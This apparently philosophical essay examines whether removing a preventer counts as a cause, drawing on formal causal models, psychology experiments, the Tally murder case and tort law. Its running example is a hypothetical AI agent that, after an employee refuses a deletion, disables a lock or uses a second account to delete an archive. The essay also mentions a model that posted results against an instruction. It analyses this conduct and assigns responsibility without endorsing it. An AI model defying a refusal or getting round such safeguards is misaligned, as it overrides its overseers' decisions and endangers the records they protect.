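The limit on which variables we may hold fixed also has a drawback when there is a backup. If the persistent agent had left the lock alone, it would have used its other route. That route's variable changes with the workaround, so we may not hold it at 0, and taking down the lock does not count as a cause of the deletion. Lee and Bareinboim accept this kind of result. They argue that without further variables, a cause with a backup has the same equations as a switch, so any definition that excludes switches must also exclude causes with backups.

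Their solution is to add variables. Let *K* be 1 if the other route is available, so that the agent uses it only if the lock holds and *K* is 1. Whether the route is available does not depend on what the agent does to the lock, so we may now hold *K* at 0. With *K* at 0 and the lock left alone, the archive survives, so taking down the lock becomes a cause. Another solution is to let the outcome record which route the agent used. Both are sensible ways to describe the case, but they mean that this definition's verdict on the workaround also depends on which variables we include.

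Its verdict on the refusal may also change when a variable is added. Suppose that a second employee could have refused the request but did not, and that the agent works around only the first employee's refusals. Let *G* be 1 if the second employee refuses, so that *T* = max(*R*, *G*). *G* does not depend on *R*, so we may hold it at 1. If the second employee had refused and the first had not, the lock would have gone on, the agent would not have worked around it, and the archive would have survived. Neither change alone would have saved the archive. The workaround and the absence of the lock, which come between the refusal and the deletion, are both causes of the deletion. The alternative fails condition 3's test, because an agent faced with the first employee's refusal keeps the lock off whatever the second employee says. So the refusal seems to be a cause after all.

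A stricter reading of condition 2 avoids this. It requires each event along the path to pass the test with the same variables held at the same values, and the events here do not. But Lee and Bareinboim's own treatment of a firing squad, in which a captain's order causes a prisoner's death, appears to need the looser reading. Lee and Bareinboim prove that certain verdicts of "not a cause" still hold when variables are added, and leave open whether verdicts do so in general.

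The definition also makes the antidote a cause of survival when nobody has poisoned the coffee, so it makes the idle veto a cause of the archive's survival. Lee and Bareinboim would handle such cases with a separate normality ranking.

### Verdicts on the refusal and the workaround

We calculated the verdicts in the table from the equations, using Lee and Bareinboim's restatements of the two NESS definitions. "Ranked" means Halpern's modified definition with a normality ranking. That definition leaves three verdicts on the refusal open because they depend on how we rank the imagined situation against an afternoon when an agent defied a refusal.

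Beckers and Vennekens's condition is the only one that never counts the refusal as a cause in these models, but it also does not count a workaround as a cause when the workaround has a backup. This gives some support to the view that the refusal did not cause the deletion, since the models that count it as a cause do so by separating parts of a process that would have led to the deletion either way. The support is limited, because no definition in the table gives the expected verdict in every row.

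| Event and model | Halpern, modified | Ranked | Beckers and Vennekens | Counterfactual NESS | Productive actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: forestalling, without *T* | No | No | No | Depends on what counts as part of a path | No |
| Refusal: forestalling, with *T* | Yes | Depends on the ranking | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal: forestalling, with *T* and *G* | Yes | Depends on the ranking | No | Yes | Yes, on the looser reading |
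| Refusal: bypassing, with *P* and *Q* | Yes | Depends on the ranking | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal: bypassing, with *Route* | No | No | No | No | No |
| Workaround: forestalling, with or without *T* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workaround: bypassing, in either model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workaround: lock taken down, other route in reserve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Workaround: the same, with *K* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

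## How people judge cases of double prevention

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would say about pilots, pillars and triggers. Psychologists have tested such cases on larger groups. Their stories usually involve a producer who starts a process that leads to an outcome, a preventer who is set to stop it, and a double preventer who blocks the preventer.

Early results conflicted. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) describes a 2005 experiment by Walsh and Sloman in which two people each try to remove a barrier so that a marble can hit a coin and make it land heads. Most participants said that neither person caused the coin to land heads, although one of them had removed the barrier. In a 2009 experiment by Chang, someone removes a barrier in front of a train, which then knocks over a house of cards. Participants gave double preventers like this one an average rating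 above 6 on a 7-point scale. The two experiments used different questions, and only Walsh and Sloman's story had a second person attempting the same thing.

People also give conflicting answers about abstract statements. When participants learned only that A prevents B and B prevents C, most in one experiment concluded that A prevents C, while most in another concluded that A causes or allows C. Some people may lose track of the negatives, which is a reason to test people with stories and perhaps also to avoid phrases like "prevented a preventer" when describing an agent's actions to a manager.

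### Deliberate and accidental interference

Lombrozo suspected that it matters whether the double preventer acts deliberately. In one of her stories, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob pulls at the power cord, Carol steps on the cord before it comes out, and the music starts. In another story, which is closer to the archive case, Doug orders pens through an office system. Eunice presses a button that would normally cancel the order, but Frank has already disabled cancellations.

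Sixty-four students and local residents each read one version of one story. In each version, the producer acted either deliberately or by accident, and so did the double preventer. Participants rated how appropriate it was to say that each character caused the outcome, from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate). Producers averaged 5.08, double preventers 4.66 and preventers 1.41. When the producer and double preventer both acted deliberately, their ratings did not reliably differ. When both acted by accident, participants rated the producer higher. Only 16 people read each combination, so the lack of a reliable difference when both acted deliberately is weak evidence that no difference exists.

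Lombrozo explains the pattern with William James's comparison between iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, and Romeo, who finds a way round a wall to reach Juliet. When an outcome is somebody's goal, it would probably have come about by one route or another, so people may care less about the physical route it actually took. An agent that looks for another way after a refusal is pursuing a goal as Romeo does.

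Wanting the outcome did not have the same effect as bringing it about deliberately. In a follow-up with 239 online participants, some read that Carol wanted the music to start and planned to step on the cord, but the thought made her so nervous that she lost her balance and landed on it. Across both stories, slips of this kind lowered the double preventer's average rating from 4.59 to 3.88, and the producer's only from 4.94 to 4.75. The gap between the two grew in the office story but stayed at about 0.6 points in the juggling story.

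A further experiment, with 192 participants, used stories that didn't involve people. In one, a shrimp eats plankton containing a chemical that makes its skin reflect ultraviolet light. Another food contains a chemical that would neutralise the first, and a third food contains one that binds to the neutraliser. Across this and similar stories about furniture coatings, the average ratings were 5.43 for the producer, 3.96 for the double preventer and 1.44 for the preventer. The double preventer's rating rose when participants read that the outcome served a function, such as controlling the shrimp's temperature, but it stayed below the producer's. Participants correctly answered only about 77% of the comprehension questions about the particular shrimp or piece of furniture, so some may have misunderstood the story they were rating.

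Thanawala and Erb (2024), in *Revisiting causal pluralism*, challenge Lombrozo's account. A conference paper, also called *Revisiting Causal Pluralism*, reports two preregistered experiments with 400 and 450 participants. Deliberate action raised ratings for both the producer and the double preventer, so intention seems to do more than make people overlook a missing physical connection. Participants also seemed to think a process linked the double preventer to the outcome. If so, a high rating for Carol doesn't show that people accept causation without a connecting process, because they may have assumed there was one.

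### When the double preventer acts last

Thanawala and Erb also varied the order of events in the scanner story. As Quillien and colleagues describe it, Anna puts a package without the required label on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would stop it, and Clara disconnects the scanner. Participants rated Clara above Anna when Clara acted last, but rated Anna higher when Clara acted second, whether Anna or Brad acted last. Depending on the order, an accidental double preventer could even get a higher rating than a deliberate producer.

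The high ratings for Clara are awkward for Skow, who relies on such judgments being mostly correct. On his view she is not a cause in any of these versions, because she only blocks the scanner.

Participants overwhelmingly agreed that the package would not have arrived without Anna, even in the orders in which they gave her a low rating. Thanawala and Erb take this as evidence against theories in which people judge causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. Quillien and colleagues reply that it refutes only simple versions of them.

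### Which alternatives people imagine

According to the newer theories, people imagine many variations on what happened, some more readily than others, and judge a cause by how closely the outcome varies with it. In the counterfactual effect size model, the strength of a cause is its correlation with the outcome across those variations.

To apply this to the archive, let *c* be the probability that people imagine the agent's delete command being sent, *p* that they imagine the lock being on, and *d* that they imagine someone removing it. The command makes a difference unless the lock is on and nobody removes it, so it raises the chance of deletion by 1 − *p* + *pd*. Removing the lock matters only if there is both a command and a lock, so it raises the chance by *cp*. We multiply either figure by √[*x*(1 − *x*) / *e*(1 − *e*)] to turn it into a correlation. Here *x* is the probability of the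 cause in question, and *e* = *c*(1 − *p* + *pd*) is the probability of deletion.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that delete commands are ordinary (*c* = 0.9) and removing locks is unusual (*d* = 0.2).

| How readily people imagine the lock | Strength of the command | Strength of removing the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Readily (*p* = 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Rarely (*p* = 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.17 |

The deletion depends on both events in both rows, but the stronger cause changes. If locks are normal, commands usually fail, and removing the lock makes most of the difference. If locks are rare, removing one would usually change nothing.

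Quillien and colleagues use the same model to explain the results about order, assuming that people more readily imagine a recent event having gone differently than an earlier one. When fitted to Thanawala and Erb's data, the model keeps the first event as it was with a probability of 0.92, the second with 0.71 and the third with 0.17. These figures come from the ratings they are meant to explain, so they show that the theory can fit the data, not that it is true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* offers some independent support for the general idea that people imagine alternatives. It cites eye-tracking evidence that they do so when judging whether one object's collision with another caused something.

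A more direct test is to have people imagine a particular alternative. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) describes an accident in which Mike knocks against a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter bumps into Jack, so the bottle falls and spills. People tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter didn't. In one experiment, 408 participants watched a video with the same causal structure. Before rating the causes, some described what had happened, and others imagined what would have happened without the double preventer.

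Imagining this narrowed the gap between the ratings for the producer and the double preventer. O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022) fitted the effect size model to the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*. The model's estimates, which are not raw averages, were 0.89 for the producer and 0.44 for the double preventer after the plain description, and 0.78 and 0.59 after the imagination exercise.

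### Broken rules and expected barriers

People also tend to assign more causal responsibility to whoever broke a rule. In a 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser, which Lombrozo summarises, a computer crashes because two people have logged on, only one of whom had permission. Participants considered the one without permission more causally responsible, although both logins were necessary for the crash.

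*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test for double prevention. In the first experiment, 626 people in the United States read a version of the bottle story. Each gave a single rating, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), of how far they agreed that either Mike or Peter caused the spill. The second experiment used five new stories and had about 2,000 participants. In one story, James does paperwork all morning, which always tires him, and orders coffee after lunch. The barista is in a bad mood and secretly gives him decaf, and by late afternoon James is tired. Some participants read that he has coffee every day, others that he almost never does.

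| Story | Producer | Double preventer |
|---|---|---|
| Peter bumps into Jack by accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Peter pushes Jack on purpose, and Jack is a skilled juggler | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Peter pushes Jack on purpose, and Jack is slow and can hardly reach | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Five new stories, expected preventer | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Five new stories, unexpected preventer | 0.73 | 0.71 |

People judge the double preventer to be more of a cause when the preventer is normal, as the model predicts. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if people attend only to what actually interacts with the outcome, since Jack never touches the bottle and James never drinks real coffee.

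The version with the slow Jack is a doubtful test because participants may have thought he would have dropped the bottle anyway, in which case Peter prevented nothing. The coffee story avoids this problem, since real coffee would presumably have kept James awake whether or not he usually drank it. The effect was strong in that story but much weaker in one about lactose, where participants favoured the double preventer in both versions. Across all five stories, the evidence for the effect was only moderate.

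The table also doesn't isolate the effect of breaking a rule. Peter's rating is higher when he pushes Jack than when he bumps into him, but the push is deliberate as well as wrong, and the description of Jack changes too. In the second experiment, the double preventer does something abnormal in every version, so there is no version where he acts normally to compare with.

### Predictions for the archive

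These experiments tested judgments about people, chemicals and coatings, so applying the results to AI agents is a prediction. The clearest case is one in which two agents divide the work. One agent's delete command is waiting in the queue, and the other removes the lock at 2:50 pm, knowing that the employee has refused. The second agent's causal rating should be higher because it acts on purpose, acts last, and removes a barrier that everyone expected to be there. Its defiance of the refusal should probably raise the rating too. People may well call it more of a cause of the deletion than the agent that sent the command.

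The second agent's causal rating should fall if it removed the lock by accident, or before there was any command for the lock to block. The rating may also depend on whether people think of the agent as wanting something or as a tool with a function, because Lombrozo found that functions raised the ratings of double preventers less than intentions did. A single agent that removes the lock and sends the command is both producer and double preventer, and people would presumably call it the cause without considering the lock separately.

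The employee who refused corresponds to Bob and Eunice, whose average rating was about 1.4 out of 6. This suggests that most people would reject the claim that the refusal caused the deletion. But the argument for calling the refusal a cause is that it provoked the workaround, and Eunice can't have provoked Frank, because she pressed her button after he had disabled cancellations. A proper test would need a story in which the double preventer acts because of the preventer.

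### Causation, blame and what comes to mind

These ratings may not be about causation. Henne and colleagues (2021) describe a family of theories on which people call a rule-breaker the cause because they want to blame the rule-breaker. In support, they mention a finding that people's judgments of cause and blame were highly correlated. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes a similar mismatch between causing and making a difference. Participants judged the second of two agents to be more of a cause of a victim's death, and more to blame, even though they thought the victim was more likely to have died anyway without the second agent (22.6%) than without the first (14.8%). If blame drives such answers, a high rating for an agent that defied a refusal would show only that people disapprove of the agent.

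Blame can't be the whole explanation, because people don't blame plankton, yet they still judged Lombrozo's double preventers to be causes more readily when they had a function. *The good, the bad, and the timely* also reports that people are less willing to say that someone caused an effect they neither foresaw nor intended if the effect is bad than if it is neutral or good. People looking for someone to blame should be more willing to say so when the effect is bad. The paper still allows for a link with responsibility, since people may be reluctant to hold anyone responsible for bad luck and choose their causal words to match.

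A more serious worry is that the ratings reflect what comes to mind. Henne and O'Neill's participants rated the same video differently depending on what they had just been asked to imagine, and the causal relations in a video can't depend on that. The exercise may have helped participants notice a dependence they had overlooked, in which case the later ratings would be better evidence than the earlier ones, and they are more favorable to Lewis's view. But McDermott also changed people's minds about the fielder and the wall, and Hitchcock thought that another prompt would change them back. Without an independent reason to trust one prompt over another, it is hard to say which ratings to believe.

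Lombrozo suggests that the ratings measure something real that comes in degrees. Causal claims help people predict and control what happens next, so people prefer causes whose effects would also follow in other circumstances, much as Woodward's account of stability implies. On this view, something with a low rating is a poor guide to other cases but may still be a cause.

That seems the best reading of Anna's low ratings. Participants knew that the package would not have arrived without her, and on every theory in this dispute, putting a package on a belt is a cause of its arrival. If a low rating doesn't show that Anna was not a cause, Peter's 0.44 doesn't show that he was not a cause either, and it is weak evidence against Lewis.

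High ratings are more informative, because they show that ordinary use of the word "cause" often covers removing a preventer. At least for deliberate acts, this counts against Mumford and Anjum's claim that we have no firm intuitions about double prevention. It isn't evidence against Dowe's theory, which doesn't rest on how people use the word.

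## Responsibility for removing an obstacle to harm

People are usually responsible only for what they have caused. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio imagines that she and a sniper fire at her enemy at the same time. The enemy dies, and the autopsy shows that only the sniper's bullet reached him. Sartorio is responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death, apparently because her shot didn't cause it.

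If responsibility works this way, the dispute over double prevention could determine who is responsible for the loss of the archive. Suppose one agent removes the lock while another agent's delete command is waiting. If removing a preventer doesn't count as causing the harm, the people behind the first agent can say that it only tampered with a lock. In 1894 a court judged a man in much the same position.

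### Judge Tally's telegram

Four men named Skelton set out from Scottsboro, Alabama, to kill Robert Ross, who had had an affair with a sister of three of them. Ross was on his way to catch a train at Stevenson, eighteen miles away, and didn't know they were following him. John Tally, a judge, was married to another of the sisters. The Supreme Court of Alabama's *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* describes how he waited near the Scottsboro telegraph office that morning to see whether anyone would send a message.

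Ed Ross, a relative, came in and wrote a telegram to Ross at Stevenson: "Four men on horse back with guns following. Look out." Tally talked of throwing the operator out of the office before he could send it, but another judge dissuaded him. Instead, Tally sent his own telegram to his old friend William Huddleston, the operator at Stevenson: "Do not let the party warned get away. Say nothing."

Huddleston received both messages between five and ten minutes before Ross arrived. He looked for Ross at the hotel, came back, and saw a carriage that he guessed was Ross's. He could have walked about a hundred feet to meet it, but he sent for the town marshal, beckoned to Tally's brother and went upstairs, as he later said, to copy out the warning. Ross got down from the carriage and the Skeltons opened fire from hiding. Wounded in the legs, he took shelter beside a small building. While he watched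 for the three men who had shot at him, the fourth came up behind him and killed him.

The state brought the case to remove Tally from office, but the judges still required proof beyond reasonable doubt. They cleared him of neglecting his duty to stop the Skeltons because they weren't convinced that he knew of the plan before the men left, but they found him guilty of aiding and abetting the murder. Alabama law punished people who aided a felony as if they had committed it, so he was guilty of murder and lost his office.

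In reaching this verdict, the judges held that Tally's help had to have some effect. Wanting to help was not enough, and his telegram couldn't have encouraged the Skeltons because they knew nothing of it. The judges cited an earlier case in which a man had urged a mob to kill a prisoner but was not guilty of aiding the assault, since nothing showed that anyone in the mob had heard him.

But the judges held that Tally was guilty even if Ross would probably have died anyway, as long as the telegram made the killing easier or deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". They found several such chances. With a warning, Ross might have driven on, or asked Huddleston, who was also the mayor, for protection. After the first shot, he might have run to a hotel about a hundred feet away. He would also have known to look out for a fourth man.

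One judge, Head, dissented. He doubted that Tally had meant to help the killers, and he doubted that Huddleston would have delivered the warning before the shooting began even without Tally's telegram. The second doubt resembles a doubt about whether a refusal would have held. If the warning would have come too late, Tally's telegram did not block anything that would have prevented the killing.

Skow classifies the case as blocking double prevention, because the warning never held the Skeltons back. His thesis therefore implies that Tally's telegram was not a cause of Ross's death. The judgment doesn't contradict him, because the judges required only that Tally contributed to the death, by a standard weaker than counterfactual dependence. A court can therefore convict someone of murder for double prevention without deciding whether double prevention is causation.

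The court's standard in Tally's case also applies clearly to cases with backups, which caused trouble for several definitions of actual cause. Suppose one agent removes the lock for a second agent that already has several promising workarounds. The deletion would very probably have happened anyway, but the first agent took away the archive's small chance of surviving. If the first agent meant to help the second, removing the lock would meet the standard.

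### Preventing someone else's aid

Tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm, has a rule for cases like this. American courts often rely on a summary of the law called the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under section 326, someone who intentionally prevents a third person from giving necessary aid to another is liable for physical harm "caused to the other by the absence of the aid". The drafters evidently accepted that an absence can be a cause.

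The Idaho Court of Appeals' *Riggs v. Colis* (1985) applies the rule against interfering with a rescuer to a knife attack in a tavern. David Riggs was on the floor and his attacker was slashing at him. Riggs's friend Danny Knapp moved to help, but John Colis pointed a second knife at Knapp and told him not to move. Colis said he had drawn the knife in self-defence, and the trial judge ruled for him without a trial. The appeal judges disagreed, because a jury might reasonably conclude that Colis was holding off a rescuer. They added that such a claim requires a victim, a rescuer and someone who interferes, and that the interference must have prevented the aid.

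The rule distinguishes preventing aid from failing to give it. The New York Appellate Division drew this distinction in *Barnes v. Dungan* (1999), where the plaintiff alleged that the defendants had stopped a co-worker from giving CPR. The judges noted that no New York court had directly addressed the issue before.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking world usually don't hold people liable for failing to prevent harm. The exceptions are people who have a special status in relation to the victim, who have undertaken to help, or who caused the danger. But courts often regard someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer as a cause of the drowning. They treat some other double preventions like failures to prevent harm, with the same exceptions.

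The encyclopedia identifies cases like the lifeguard's with what Skow calls interrupting, but this doesn't seem to fit his definition. A lifeguard who is still on the beach has not begun to hold back the drowning, so stopping the lifeguard is blocking, and so is stopping Knapp before he reaches Riggs. If courts regularly treat people who block rescuers as causes, they distinguish causes from non-causes differently than Skow does.

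The law does treat double prevention differently from other actions when two people act at once. If two defendants each do something sufficient to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. But if each removes a preventer and either removal would have been sufficient, courts mostly hold neither liable. If courts extended this pattern to software, and two agents each sent a delete command that was sufficient by itself, the people answerable for both agents would be liable. If two agents instead disabled the same lock at the same moment and a third agent's waiting command then ran, the people answerable for the two that disabled the lock would probably not be liable. The causal classification would then make a large difference to liability, though it is hard to see why the people answerable for disabling the lock deserve to escape it.

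### Moore's near-causes

Moore denies that double preventers are causes, so in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) he bases their responsibility on the harm's dependence on what they did. Mumford and Anjum illustrate the idea in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* with Peter Parker. Soon after becoming Spider-Man, Parker lets a thief escape, and the thief later kills Parker's uncle. Parker could have prevented the death, and on Moore's view this may be enough to make him responsible for it.

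But this kind of responsibility is weaker. Moore defends the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it, other things being equal. Holding someone under water until they drown is worse than standing by while they drown. If double prevention is never causation, the doctrine seems to group it with standing by.

But pulling a trigger is double prevention, so Moore has to say that someone who shoots a person in the heart does not strictly cause the death. He admits, though, that the shooting looks as bad as stabbing the person in the heart. Skow reports that Moore therefore amends the doctrine to say that causing a harm and being its "near-cause" are both worse than allowing it. On this view, some double preventions are near-causes and others are not, but Moore can't define what makes something a near-cause.

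The missing definition matters because the doctrine was meant to explain, by appealing to causation, why some acts are worse than others. If near-causes are just as bad as causes, something other than causation must explain why, and Moore does not say what.

Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, argues that Moore's view would be better if he accepted absences as causes and effects. Because he rejects them, Moore needs two grounds of responsibility, one for what people cause and another for cases such as negligence. He also has to deny that a beheading causes death, because the victim dies from a lack of blood to the brain, which is an absence. If he accepted absences, causation could be the basis of responsibility in all these cases. The account would still need something besides causation to explain why the gardener is to blame for the dead plants and the Queen is not,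 when neither of them watered the plants.

Lawyers also disagree about whether to treat omissions as causes or as a separate ground of responsibility. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that omissions can cause outcomes. Stark thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should recognise omissions as causes. For someone who favours a separate ground, it is not a defect that Moore's account has two parts.

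### Making, allowing and enabling

Sarah McGrath's 2003 paper on the distinction between making and allowing reverses Moore's approach. She counts all double prevention as causation, but denies that every double preventer makes the harm happen. Those who don't make it happen lack what she calls "causation by connection", which Skow says she can't define either. She considers a version of the doctrine on which making harm happen is worse than allowing it, but in the end rejects the doctrine.

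Samuel Rickless argued in 2011 that removing a barrier to harm is, other things being equal, only as bad as allowing the harm. He makes an exception for double preventers who start a new causal sequence, such as someone who shoots another person. In one of his examples, a person with a noose around their neck stands on a trapdoor that has begun to break, and a laser is holding the door in place. Someone turns the laser away, the door finishes breaking and the person falls. Rickless holds that turning the laser away only allows an existing sequence to continue.

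Skow replies to all three that his own distinction is enough. He argues that the double preventions that seem as bad as causing harm are the interrupting ones, which he counts as causes, so nobody needs to define near-causes or causation by connection. Suppose Suzy shoves away one of two leaning pillars and the other falls on someone's leg. This seems worse than stopping a distant boulder that would have rolled into place and shielded the person from a falling pillar. Skow also thinks turning the laser away is as bad as an ordinary case of causing harm.

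He seems right about the laser, but his distinction doesn't explain why. Suppose someone turns the laser away one second before the door starts to break. The laser has not yet held anything back, so this is blocking, but it hardly seems less bad than turning the laser away just after. Tally's case is a problem for the same reason. If his telegram counts as allowing harm, it should be about as bad as staying at home and sending no warning, with the same wish to see Ross dead. Most people would probably think stopping somebody else's warning is worse.

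The laser is much like a lock with a command waiting behind it. On Rickless's view, an agent that removes the lock for another agent has done something only as bad as allowing the deletion. On Skow's view, it has done something as bad as causing the deletion, but only if the command was already waiting. An employee who had refused the request probably wouldn't care whether the command came before or after the lock's removal.

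### Life support and the proper baseline

When machines are keeping alive a patient who has no prospect of recovery, many people think disconnecting the machines is easier to justify than giving the patient a painless poison. One explanation is that disconnecting them only allows the patient to die. Skow can't accept this explanation, because the machines are already preventing the patient's death. Disconnecting them interrupts that prevention, so on his view it causes the death.

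His suggested answer uses an idea of Moore's, that an act can return someone to a "morally appropriate baseline". Such an act is morally no worse than allowing the harm, even if it causes it. It must meet two conditions:

1. The act only returns the victim to the state they would have been in if nobody had provided the protection.
2. It would have been permissible to leave the victim in that state from the beginning.

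A doctor who disconnects the machines may well meet both conditions. Someone who turns away the laser seems to fail condition 2, because it would be wrong to leave a person on a breaking trapdoor when saving them is so easy.

But the conditions seem to excuse too much. Suppose a greedy heir slips into the hospital and disconnects the same machines. The patient returns to the same state, and it would have been just as permissible never to connect the machines, but the heir's act still looks like killing. The heir has no authority to withdraw the protection, and the two conditions don't mention authority.

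The same gap appears with the archive. If the company was free to store its records without a lock, an agent that removes the lock returns the archive to a permissible state. The agent meets both conditions, though it had no permission to remove the lock. An employee who approves a deletion also removes a lock, but adding a condition about authority gives a reason to judge the two differently, because the argument then covers the employee and excludes the agent that defies a refusal. The company's own authority may also be limited, for instance if it has a duty to its customers to keep their records safe.

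The baseline argument can excuse only removing the lock, not a delete command that the same agent then sends.

### Is disabling worse than bypassing?

The causal dispute changes little for an agent that works alone, because its delete command is a cause of the deletion either way. Disabling is no worse than bypassing as far as the loss of this archive goes.

Disabling the lock may be worse than using a second account because of its other effects. If the lock protects several archives, disabling it exposes all of them, and employees may keep relying on it without knowing that it no longer works. Using a second account leaves the lock working for everyone else. Disabling a lock just after a refusal is also fairly clear evidence that the agent was trying to defeat the refusal, whereas an agent that uses a second account may have misjudged how far the refusal extended. This last difference disappears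 if the agent using the second account fully understood the refusal.

When two agents divide the work, Moore's theory gives a different ranking. An agent that only removes the lock is at most a near-cause, while one that bypasses it by sending a command from a second account is a cause. So if either is worse, it is the one that bypasses the lock. This is hard to accept if both agents knew about the refusal and were trying to get the archive deleted.

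### The developer and the deployer

It is doubtful whether software can deserve blame, and any compensation has to come from a person or a company. The obvious candidates are the agent's developer and its deployer, here the company that owns the archive. Either might object that the agent chose the workaround itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person's free and highly culpable act can break the legal chain of causation between a defendant's act and the harm. The later actor must be a responsible human being, and the defendant must not have supplied the motive. A software agent is not human, so it does not meet the first condition. Its developer and deployer may also have supplied whatever serves as its motive, through its training and instructions.

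Even if the agent chose freely, that would not clearly excuse its developers and deployers. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that people can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does, though not necessarily the only ones to blame, if they intentionally create the conditions for it in a way that causes it. A deployer would meet this condition if it wanted the archive gone and set the agent to work expecting it to get around the employee. Most developers and deployers don't intend this, so the case against them would usually be that they were careless.

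Carelessness is often a failure to do something, such as close the second account. If omissions aren't causes, the deployer's failure to close that account did not cause the deletion. But the deployer had probably undertaken to look after the records, and it created the danger by giving an agent access to them. These match two of the exceptions under which the law holds people liable for omissions, provided the harm depends on the omission. The deployer could therefore be liable whether or not omissions are causes.

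The developer also acted by releasing the agent. Its knowledge at the time matters more than whether we describe its fault as an act or an omission. OpenAI paused access to its model after it had posted results against an instruction. A developer that learned of such an incident and changed nothing could hardly claim ignorance when its agent later got around a refusal.

The developer also can't easily shift responsibility by pointing to the open account. Simester holds that one party's failure to prevent an outcome can't relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark traces this to Simester's view that "direct" causation is sufficient by itself. On that view, if the developer's release of the agent directly caused the deletion, the developer is causally responsible despite the deployer's poor security. But a developer's part in what its agent does months later may not be direct, in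 which case the principle would not settle whether the developer is responsible.

### The person who refused

Ed Ross, who sent the warning, was in the same position as the employee who refused. The Alabama judges were certain that Tally would never have sent his telegram without the warning. The warning therefore led to the act that defeated it, just as the refusal led to the workaround. None of the judges suggested that Ed Ross was at all to blame for his relative's death.

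The law gives one reason to think the employee did not cause the deletion. According to the encyclopedia, courts don't treat defendants as causing a harm if their actions made it less likely, even if it would not have happened without those actions. The employee's refusal made the deletion less likely, because approval would have made it all but certain, whereas the agent's workarounds might have failed.

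This reason doesn't apply to everything that followed, because refusing made the agent more likely to disable the lock. If another archive is lost because the lock is off, it might have survived had the employee approved the request. The employee may then be one of the causes of that loss, but being a cause is not enough for blame. The employee had the authority and a good reason to refuse, and did not intend the workaround.

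On Blomberg's account, an employee who secretly wanted the lock disabled and refused in order to provoke the agent would be to blame. Carelessness is a more likely fault. If the employee knew that this agent disables locks when people refuse its requests, and could have suspended it before answering, we might blame the employee for leaving the agent running, but not for refusing.
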